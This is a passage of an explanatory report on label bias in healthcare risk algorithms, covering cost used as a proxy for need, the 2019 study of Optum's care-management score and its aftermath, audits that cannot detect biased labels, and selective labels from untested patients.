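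Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this reversal with an example from policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests will still give that person the higher score, because heavy policing also makes future arrests more likely. Similarly, if two patients have the same recorded diagnoses but one sees doctors far more often, the patient who rarely goes is probably sicker than her record suggests. A model trained on cost will rank her below the frequent visitor.

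The general condition is that, among people whose other features are alike, the feature is related to the proxy label in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the later published version of the paper, treats past spending and demographic details as care management's equivalents of neighbourhood, which suggests that leaving them out of the model could help. Past spending is especially troublesome because barriers tend to last. A person who could not afford care last year often won't be able to afford it next year, so past spending predicts future spending partly because it reflects the barrier.

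Other features can also measure contact with the health system more than illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study of stroke prediction in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are more common in the records of people who use a lot of care.

### A model with only sound measurements

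Removing every sign of access from the features makes the distortion smaller without eliminating it. Suppose a model has only sound clinical measurements that a research team took from everyone, and it still predicts cost. Two diseases, P and Q, are equally common, and each requires $10,000 of care. Three-quarters of the people with disease P are in group A, and three-quarters of those with disease Q are in group B. With α at 0.8 and 0.4 as before, the average recorded costs are

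disease P: 0.75 × $8,000 + 0.25 × $4,000 = $7,000

disease Q: 0.25 × $8,000 + 0.75 × $4,000 = $5,000

The model's scores are these averages, so two people with the same disease now get the same score whatever their group, which is an improvement. The average score is $6,500 in group A and $5,500 in group B, compared with $8,000 and $4,000 from a model that used group membership. But everyone with disease Q ranks below everyone with disease P, although the two diseases require the same amount of care. Members of group A with disease Q also lose out, because most people with their disease have had trouble getting treatment.

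Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how label bias interacts with features that reveal a person's group. They used seven datasets, two of them made up of medical images. They relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in the training data but kept the correct labels for testing. Access barriers have a similar effect when they lower the recorded costs of people who need care. They also varied how well the features predicted group membership and how many members of the disadvantaged group were in the training data. Underrepresentation did less harm than researchers commonly suppose, but label bias combined with revealing features could be far more damaging. Recruiting more patients from group B into a health system's training data would therefore do little to correct a biased cost label, because their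 costs will contain the same error.

### When poor access raises costs

The formula C = α·N assumes that unmet need costs nothing. In reality, a person who can't get a routine appointment may later arrive at hospital in an ambulance. Let β be the emergency spending that eventually results from each dollar of care that a person misses. Recorded cost is then

C = α·N + β·(1 − α)·N

If β is 0.5, recorded costs come to 90% of need in group A and 70% in group B, so group B appears healthier than it is. If β is 1.5, they come to 110% and 130%, so group B appears sicker than it is. The bias changes direction when β passes 1, where missed care costs as much as providing it would have.

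There is some evidence that missed care leads to worse illness. In the Gallup survey, about a quarter of adults, and just under half of the uninsured, reported that they or someone in their household had a health problem worsen in the past year after postponing care because of its cost (Newsday's *About 1 in 3 Americans skipped medical care in recent months* (2026)). The article, written by the Associated Press, also describes an uninsured Texan with heart failure who could not afford the surgery she needed and planned to rely on emergency care. Neither the survey nor her case provides a value for β, which must vary a great deal between illnesses. Missed asthma treatment can lead to an emergency within days, but untreated high blood pressure may take decades to cause a stroke, so a one-year label will miss most of the later costs.

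The direction of the bias also depends on what the label counts. Poor access tends to reduce specialist visits and planned operations, and it can increase emergency visits and avoidable admissions. A health system might therefore underestimate a neighbourhood's need with one label and overestimate it with another. Overestimation would give the neighbourhood's patients more places in a care programme, but the high scores would go to those whose untreated illness had already put them in hospital. Patients still heading for a crisis would have low costs and low scores.

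A high score doesn't always lead to more help. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could concentrate on those likely to leave soon. Patients from poorer areas had higher utilisation labels and longer predicted stays, so they would have missed out on this help. The developers abandoned the algorithm before anyone used it.

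### How a biased score passes an audit

In the population of 2,000, 100 people in group A and 200 in group B are in need. Suppose 80% of those in need in group A have high costs, compared with 40% in group B, and nobody who is not in need has high costs. Each group then has 80 high-cost people. A model that identifies high-cost people perfectly gives all 160 the same high score. The programme fills its 150 places by lottery among them, taking 75 from each group on average.

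| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 100 | 200 |
| People with high costs | 80 | 80 |
| People selected | 75 | 75 |
| Selection rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Sensitivity for high cost | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| False positive rate for high cost | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value for high cost | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity for need | 75% | 37.5% |

An auditor with access to the cost records would find demographic parity, equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates, equal predictive value and perfect calibration. Some of these criteria normally conflict, which prompts people to ask why the groups differ. Here the barriers have equalised the label's base rates, so the scores meet every criterion at once. Yet a person in need in group A is twice as likely to get a place as a person in need in group B.

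A clinician who examined all 150 selected patients would find nothing wrong, because every one of them is in need. The errors are among the people with low scores. In group A, 20 of the 920 low scorers are in need (2.2%), compared with 120 of the 920 in group B (13.0%), so a low scorer in group B is six times as likely to be in need.

No test that compares the scores with recorded costs can detect this. A second population could have identical cost records, scores and selections, but with care reaching everyone who needs it and only the 160 people with high costs in need. In that population the programme reaches 93.8% of those in need in each group, and the score is fair. Any test calculated from scores, groups and costs must give the same result in both populations. A third population could have the same records with all the hidden need in group A. To tell these populations apart, an auditor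 needs information from outside the cost records, such as blood tests or a health survey. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* has the same limitation with diagnoses, because its correction for poor access depends on quantities that diagnosis data alone can't supply.

Auditing against cost can also penalise a fairer model. The model that had only sound clinical measurements gave group B an average score of $5,500, but the group's average recorded cost was $4,000. An auditor would conclude that the model overestimates group B's costs by an average of $1,500 per person and underestimates group A's by the same amount. Recalibrating it to remove these errors would widen the gap between the average scores from $1,000 to $4,000, even though the groups have equal needs.

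This problem also occurs in real populations. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, reports in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* that the algorithm they examined was well calibrated by race for total health costs. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) predicts whether people in a US survey will make ten or more medical visits in a year. It recommends a version of equal opportunity to patient advocates, to ensure that the model doesn't overlook disadvantaged people who need care. But the label records visits made rather than visits needed, so the criterion protects only people who make at least ten visits and leaves out someone who needed ten but managed two.

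*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating medical AI before use, credits Paulus and Kent with showing in 2020 that a model can be calibrated within groups and still score people with the most unmet need too low. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should ask whether the target and label are adequate before they consider any parity metric. That order is right, because equal performance on a label is useful only to the extent that the label is adequate.

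### How low scores can affect later records

A risk score also influences the records used to train later models. Liu and colleagues make this point about automated decisions in general, since each new model learns from past decisions and their outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical programme that improves patients' health but raises their costs. A model trained on the later costs would score these patients as needier, even though their health had improved.

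Suppose a patient from group A and a patient from group B each need $10,000 of care. With α at 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, their recorded costs are $8,000 and $4,000. A programme admits everyone who scores above $6,000, so the patient from group A gets a place. A nurse arranges the missing tests and appointments, and that patient's recorded cost rises to $10,000. The patient from group B is not admitted, and their recorded cost stays at $4,000. The ratio between the two costs has risen from 2 to 2.5. If the health system retrains its model on the new records, the model will predict a wider gap than before.

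The same can happen with tests and diagnoses. Chang and colleagues warn that acting on models trained on unequal testing could reinforce undertesting, because when a patient's predicted risk of infection is low, a doctor has less reason to order the blood culture that would show the prediction to be wrong. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 studies, describes a similar loop in digital health tools, where gaps in the data lead to gaps in services, which lead to further gaps in the data.

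The strength of the loop depends on how the programme affects costs. If it prevented expensive admissions, its patients' recorded costs and future scores would fall, freeing places for others. The Camden trial gives little reason to expect this. Meanwhile, the patient from group B may not get a high score until the untreated illness leads to an expensive emergency.

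## The care management algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known evidence that a cost label distorts selection comes from the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial risk score, because its vendor treats the method as a trade secret and hospitals can't release their patients' records. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the input features, target label and scores of one widely sold algorithm, along with the medical records of the people it scored. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were studying the effects of care management programmes when routine checks showed that Black patients generally had lower scores than equally sick white patients.

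### The hospital and its patients

All the patients received primary care from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, under contracts that made the hospital bear part of the financial risk of their care. The study mainly compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as white and gave no other race or ethnicity. Because each patient got a new score every year, the data contain 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. Everyone had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

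The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims. Its features included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for care management, and left the decision to patients' own doctors for scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

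To compare the scores with illness, Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. They also collected blood pressure readings and laboratory results. They then tested the score for calibration to cost and to need, using these measures of illness to represent need.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

The algorithm's scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, a difference of about 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%.

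The algorithm failed the illness test throughout the range of scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in the death rate and the blood sugar gap to a 30% difference.

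Black patients at this hospital cost more than white patients, averaging $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Given their average cost, the health system spent roughly 18% less on them than it would have spent on white patients with as many illnesses.

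Black and White patients also used different kinds of care. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94 for White patients) but nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35, against 0.19), and they spent more days in hospital. They generated less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergencies and dialysis. This fits the formula in which missed care eventually leads to emergency spending. The extra emergency spending narrowed the cost gap but did not close it.

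Part of the $1,801 gap reflects differences in illness rather than barriers to care, because Black and white patients differed in which illnesses they had as well as how many. High blood pressure, which is usually cheap to treat, affected 44% of Black patients and 29% of white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap fell to $1,144, so more than a third of the original difference came from the mix of conditions. The remaining $1,144 is the better estimate of how much less the system spent on equally ill Black patients, although the severity of an illness can vary among patients with the same diagnosis.

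Lack of insurance can't explain this gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that distance, transport, inflexible jobs and childcare keep poorer patients from getting care even when they are insured, and that distrust and discrimination affect Black patients at any income. They cite a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. But the hospital's data don't show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

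### What demographic parity would have shown

An auditor who compared only selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients rather than Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the hospital put forward automatically at the 97th percentile, a clear violation of parity in their favour. Average scores came close to meeting the loosest version of parity, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients.

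The table below shows the selection rates these shares imply, with the top 3% of the sample (about 3,000 patient-years) counted as 3,000 places.

| | Black patients | White patients | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-years in the sample | 11,929 | 88,080 | |
| Places under the algorithm | 531 (4.5%) | 2,469 (2.8%) | 1.6 |
| Places under parity | 358 (3.0%) | 2,642 (3.0%) | 1.0 |
| Places in the need-based simulation | 1,395 (11.7%) | 1,605 (1.8%) | 6.4 |

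The algorithm selected white patients at 63% of the rate for Black patients. Under the 80% rule, that would have counted as evidence of adverse impact on white patients. A hospital that then enforced parity would have reassigned about a third of Black patients' places to white patients, who were considerably healthier than Black patients with the same score.

An auditor who knew that Black patients were sicker might still have made this mistake, because the selection rates seemed to match the difference in illness. Black patients had about 1.6 times as many chronic conditions on average as white patients, and the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate. But a programme that takes the top 3% draws on the very ill, and a moderate difference between two groups' averages can mean a much larger difference in how many of their members are very ill. To see the bias, the auditor had to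 compare the illness of Black and white patients who had the same score.

### The swap behind the 46.5%

The study's most quoted result, which comes from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation repeatedly gives the place of a white patient above the threshold to a Black patient below it who has more chronic conditions. It stops when the next white patient to leave would be as ill as the next Black patient to enter. By then, about 864 of the 3,000 places have gone from white to Black patients. The procedure raised the Black share at every threshold above the median.

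Nature reported the simulation's result, 46.5%, as the share of Black patients an unbiased algorithm would select, but the simulation cannot support that claim. It only transfers places from white patients to Black patients. It never admits very ill white patients from below the threshold or removes fairly healthy Black patients from above it, although a sample of this size must include both. A programme that ranked everyone by illness would make those changes too, and its share of Black patients would probably be lower.

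The simulation also moves patients according to the conditions they turned out to have, which a real score could only predict. It counts every condition equally, so a patient with high blood pressure and obesity is treated as having the same need as one with heart failure and kidney failure. The $657 difference between the two cost comparisons suggests that this matters, because it shows that Black and white patients with the same number of conditions often had different illnesses. The 46.5% therefore illustrates how large the disparity was under one definition of need, and a hospital that changed its algorithm should not expect to reach that figure.

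### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label by training three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models had the same form and excluded race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and evaluated them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

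| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, but the differences in performance were small compared with the differences in who was selected, none of which required race as an input. Black patients' share of those selected nearly doubled between the total cost model and the chronic conditions model. The total cost model selected Black patients at about 1.2 times the rate for white patients, compared with 2.0 times for the avoidable cost model and 2.7 times for the chronic conditions model.

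How much a hospital loses by switching from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions depends on what it wants the programme to do. The selected patients account for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%, which is a loss for a payer trying to find expensive people. But they account for almost the same share of avoidable spending, 18.2% instead of 18.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that care management saves money mainly by preventing crises, and that it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. If they are right, total cost was a poor target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

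The experiment is stronger evidence about labels than the swap, because it compares models that someone could use. However, one of the models was trained to predict the count of chronic conditions, which is also one of the measures used to compare them. Its lead in the fourth column was therefore expected, and doesn't by itself show that it identified the patients who most needed a care manager. There is also no particular reason to treat 26.7% as the correct share, since a model trained on severity or on capacity to benefit might have selected a different group.

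### What the doctors did with the scores

Doctors could correct the score because the hospital did not enrol patients on it alone. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with those whom several other rules would have chosen for the same number of places. One rule kept the actual enrolment rate at each score level but picked patients at random within each level. Another kept those rates but picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

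| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score level | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each score level | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, because in their own test the Black share of enrolled patients, 19.2%, did not differ significantly from the 18.3% that random choice would give (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients with similar scores. Selecting by predicted health within score levels found patients with nearly twice as many conditions, so sicker patients were available at the same scores.

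The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they kept the same insurance. A doctor might have passed over a very ill patient who already had good support at home, and the simulations could not account for that.

In Nature's report, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani argued that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. In his team's unpublished analyses of public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than people. The hospital data don't show whether this is also true of care management, because the doctors made their choices after seeing the algorithm's results.

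### One hospital and a count of diagnoses

The illness count misses undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients had more of these because they saw doctors less often, they were even sicker than the count suggests, and the study understated the bias. Understating the bias is more likely than overstating it, but Black patients also spent more time in hospital, and a hospital stay tends to add several diagnoses to a patient's record at once, which could have inflated their counts.

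The laboratory results avoid some of this problem because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on how anyone coded a visit, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. If doctors tested white patients routinely but Black patients mostly when they already seemed ill, the averages would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Blood pressure is the most reassuring measure, since clinics take it at most visits, whatever the reason for the visit.

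All the patients came from one hospital and had insurance, so the people with the highest barriers to care were missing. Within weeks, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same basic pattern in a national US household survey of spending and health. Among people in the highest spending group, Black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker, judging by their chronic conditions, emergency visits, nights in hospital and general health.

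In the national survey, Black people spent less on average than white people, about $4,000 a year against $5,900. In 2015–2016, 7.1% of Black people were in the top tenth of spenders, compared with 10.7% of white people, so a programme that selected the top tenth by cost would have chosen Black people at two-thirds the rate of white people. At the hospital, by contrast, the cost score chose Black patients at 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The same bias in the label produced parity gaps in opposite directions, depending on how ill the groups were and how much care they received. An auditor who relied on parity would have detected the problem in the national population but missed it at the hospital.

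Obermeyer and colleagues also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from care management, an assumption they state openly and attribute to the health systems that run such programmes. The Camden trial, published the following year, gives reason to doubt this. If the programme did little for anyone, the Black patients who missed out lost less than the headline figures imply, though the score still gave them too low a priority for help.

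### The vendor's replication and its objections

Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, made the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the company in their paper and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. After they shared their results, Optum repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. That total depends on how many Black patients were in the data, so it gives little indication of the gap for a single patient. But the replication confirmed that the problem extended well beyond one hospital.

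The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, features and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. This shows that a vendor can remove most of the measured disparity without rebuilding its system. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the new label included health and success was measured by counting health conditions. An independent measure, such as blood pressure, would have been a harder test.

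Optum accepted the calculations but, in the statement Nature quoted, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It described the cost model as one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The Columbian newspaper reported Optum's view that hospitals can and should supplement the algorithm. Optum's spokesperson, Tyler Mason, went further in an email to the magazine Undark, saying that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the tool by relying on one health system's incorrect use of it. He said the tool was for estimating future costs, not for helping doctors make decisions about care.

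These two defences are hard to reconcile. If the cost model is one of the tools a hospital should use to select patients for extra help, then a hospital that used it that way was not misusing it. The appeal to doctors' expertise is reasonable in principle, but at this hospital the doctors' involvement barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

The complaint about misuse is partly fair, since cost is the right label for setting a budget. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She noted that good practice combines several kinds of information, and thought abandoning such tools would be a mistake. The fault was a mismatch between label and purpose, so responsibility depends on what the vendor told its customers the score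 was for.

In *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, an investigation for the news site STAT, Ross (2020) found at least half a dozen other common products that predicted cost in a similar way. The makers emphasised that their software could direct resources to the neediest patients, but none of the makers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities. In one case, the algorithm gave a white patient a score four times that of a Black patient with very similar health problems. This single pair illustrates how far apart the scores of similar patients can be, but it can't show how often that happens.

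### What changed after 2019

New York's financial services and health departments quickly wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the algorithm's discriminatory results were unlawful in the state, even if unintended. Fierce Healthcare reported that the departments told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major health insurers.

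The industry said less. Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to the magazine that published Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Arcadia, another analytics company, sent a letter to customers who might have questions about its own predictive algorithms (Gleeson, in *Arcadia statement on predictive analytics and bias*). The researchers offered to help other organisations remove bias from their algorithms free of charge, according to the foundation that funded the study, in NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*

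*Algorithm used by thousands of US hospitals biased against blacks*, an early news article, reported that the company had accepted the researchers' proposed change. More than four years later, in February 2024, Obermeyer told a Senate hearing that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, but that it was unclear whether the company was selling the new version or the old one. He said that none of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed predicting cost for this purpose, and that he had seen no evidence that they had withdrawn the products. Senator Wyden claimed at the hearing that such algorithms were discriminating against 100 million patients, but this figure was his own rough guess (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). Obermeyer had estimated that the whole family of algorithms affected decisions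 about 150 million patients a year in 2019. When Wyden asked him to confirm the lower figure, he replied only that he believed the algorithms were still in use.

In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) says that many developers of cost predictors still described them as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". If so, those developers had not adopted even the simplest remedy, which is to tell customers that the algorithms predict cost. Obermeyer is well placed to know because he has worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general, but he did not say how many products were described this way. He also disclosed that he had co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, currently for free.

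Much of the reform addressed a different problem. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have stopped using tools that include a patient's race. Removing race could not have fixed Optum's algorithm, which never used it. In their later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and co-authors report that algorithms that predict the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right one but do so poorly for underserved groups. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), which quotes this passage, argues that removing race from risk assessments would harm patients of every race.

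By late 2026, buyers were still largely responsible for checking algorithms for bias. Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He offers their leaders a checklist for auditing products before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts. Hospitals would have little need for either if vendors routinely reported how their scores compare with illness in each group.

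Runquist also notes that the evidence is deepest for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. This is partly because the 2019 study's main results compare only two groups. Obermeyer told the Senate that the same bias affects poorer, rural and less educated patients. That follows from the mechanism, but his study did not measure it. At the same hearing, Mark Sendak, who co-leads a partnership of health systems working on AI, said that almost no studies had looked for bias against disabled people in the algorithms hospitals currently use. Researchers, including Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, have continued to work with the data released alongside the 2019 study. These data are a synthetic imitation of the hospital's records, so researchers can use them to test how a proposed correction behaves, but not whether the same bias exists in other hospitals or for other groups of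 patients.

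## Diagnoses, tests and admissions as labels

Access barriers and clinicians' habits can also distort the more medical-looking labels that a developer might use instead of cost, such as a diagnosis, a test result, a hospital admission or a doctor's grading of a disease. Each of these exists only because someone saw the patient and made a decision. The size and even the direction of the error vary from label to label.

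### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many diagnoses enter a patient's record only if a doctor orders a test. Researchers call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which patients have one. A developer must then decide what to do with everyone else, and a common choice is to count them as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as

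ỹ = y × t

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and t is 1 if a doctor tested for it. A patient with the disease but no test has a recorded label of 0, the same as a healthy person. Many models that predict sepsis use labels like this. Developers defend the practice on the grounds that a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else, which is a real danger.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, separate two ways in which testing can differ between groups. Disparate censorship means that doctors test the groups at different overall rates. Undertesting means that they test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in group A and 400 in group B have worrying symptoms. In each group, half of the people with symptoms have a disease, and nobody else does. If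 doctors test 200 people with symptoms in each group, the testing rate is 20% in both, so there is no disparate censorship. But group B is undertested, because doctors have tested everyone with symptoms in group A and only half of those in group B. The records will show 100 cases in each group, although group B has 200. Groups can therefore have equal testing rates, or equal selection rates, even when people at the same risk are treated differently.

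Undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's only in some cases. Using proofs and simulations, Chang and colleagues found no gap when the two groups had the same mix of features and the same risk for given features, because the model could not tell the groups apart. When one group had more high-risk people, undertesting that group produced a large gap. Even when doctors missed nearly all the cases in the lower-risk group, the two groups' C-statistics differed by at most 0.01, because the model could learn what the disease looked like from the other group. A gap also appeared when the disease presented differently in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men, but doctors used the same signs to decide whom to test. The proofs assume that the features separate ill people from healthy people perfectly, so they are more useful for identifying where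 gaps may arise than for predicting their size.

To see whether real testing rates differ, the same paper compared 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients in Boston. Doctors ordered several common tests less often for Black patients, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. That comparison didn't account for differences in illness. Chang and colleagues later matched emergency visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. In Boston, matching reduced the gap in blood counts from 9.1 percentage points (69.6% of white patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients') to 1.7, so these factors accounted for about four-fifths of it. The rest might be undertesting of Black patients or unnecessary testing of white patients, and only undertesting would leave disease out of the records.

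Selective labels also prevent an auditor from measuring sensitivity, because nobody knows how many untested people have the disease.

### When a normal heart trace predicts disease

Training only on tested patients avoids counting the untested as healthy, but it can produce a stranger error. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do for only a small minority of patients.

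In a hypothetical population, 1,000 people have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. A form of the disease that the ECG can't detect affects 10% of each group, and a form it can detect affects another 20% of those with abnormal ECGs. Doctors test 90% of all people with abnormal ECGs. Among people with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the disease, because they have symptoms, and 10% of the rest.

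| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Tested | 180 | 900 |
| Share of tested people with the disease | 50% | 30% |
| Share of untested people with the disease | 1.2% | 30% |

A model that sees only the ECG and learns only from tested people will score a normal ECG as riskier than an abnormal one. Among untested people, whom a screening tool is supposed to help, an abnormal ECG carries the higher risk. The doctors in this example are not biased, and the better they are at spotting the hidden disease from symptoms, the more misleading the tested sample becomes.

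Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They took three models already trained on large collections of ECGs and trained them further on patients who had undergone catheterisation. The label was whether doctors opened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models had C-statistics of 0.74 to 0.77. They were then applied to 65,854 visits by patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Those patients had no label, so the researchers used major cardiac events in the next 30 days instead. The three models had C-statistics of 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from ranking patients at random.

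The researchers also trained models on ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone the catheter test, and applied the models to the same untested patients. A model trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery had a C-statistic of 0.71. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients it scored lowest to 30.5% in the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had a C-statistic of 0.31, and the event rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7% as its scores rose. A model trained on a label that combined all forms of the syndrome had a C-statistic of 0.52, little better than chance.

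Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for missed disease, because they can have other causes and many missed cases never lead to one. However, the models also ranked deaths in the wrong order, and a simulation in which the true disease was known produced the same reversal. In the simulation, correcting for who was tested by using the ECG alone left the C-statistic at 0.38. A correction that also used the other information doctors had raised it to 0.64, but hospital records often lack that information. The study shows how badly a selective label can mislead, but it did not compare patients by race or income, so it does not show which groups would lose most.

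### Recorded diabetes and measured diabetes

Giving everyone a blood test removes the selection in who gets tested, so recorded diagnoses can be compared directly with the disease itself. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on measured test values. It then compared how many people with undiagnosed disease each model would find if it were used to select 10% of participants for testing.

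For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The share found among white participants did not change. Undiagnosed diabetes was more common in non-white participants, at 2.6% compared with 0.7%, so the model trained on diagnoses missed most cases in the group with the higher rate. Training on blood tests also raised the share of anaemia cases found, from 12% to 23% among men and from 25% to 43% among people under 55.

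The improvement from 32% to 89% came mostly from selecting more people. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the other model. Selecting 74% of them at random would have found about 74% of the cases, so the model did only 1.2 times as well as chance within the group, about the same as the other model. The new label corrected the ranking of non-white participants against white ones but hardly improved their ranking against each other. About 3% of those selected had the disease, which is acceptable when the next step is a cheap blood test but too low for filling 150 places with a nurse.

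Demographic parity would have counted against the better model, which selected 74% of one group and, because the overall limit was 10%, less than 10% of the other.

### Admissions, readmissions and emergency visits

Hospital admission is an imperfect label for illness, although it can seem safer than a diagnosis because people rarely spend a night in hospital without being ill. A person is admitted only if they become ill enough, reach the hospital and convince a doctor that they need a bed. Emergencies caused by missed care push admissions up, while difficulty reaching hospital and doctors' decisions there can push them down.

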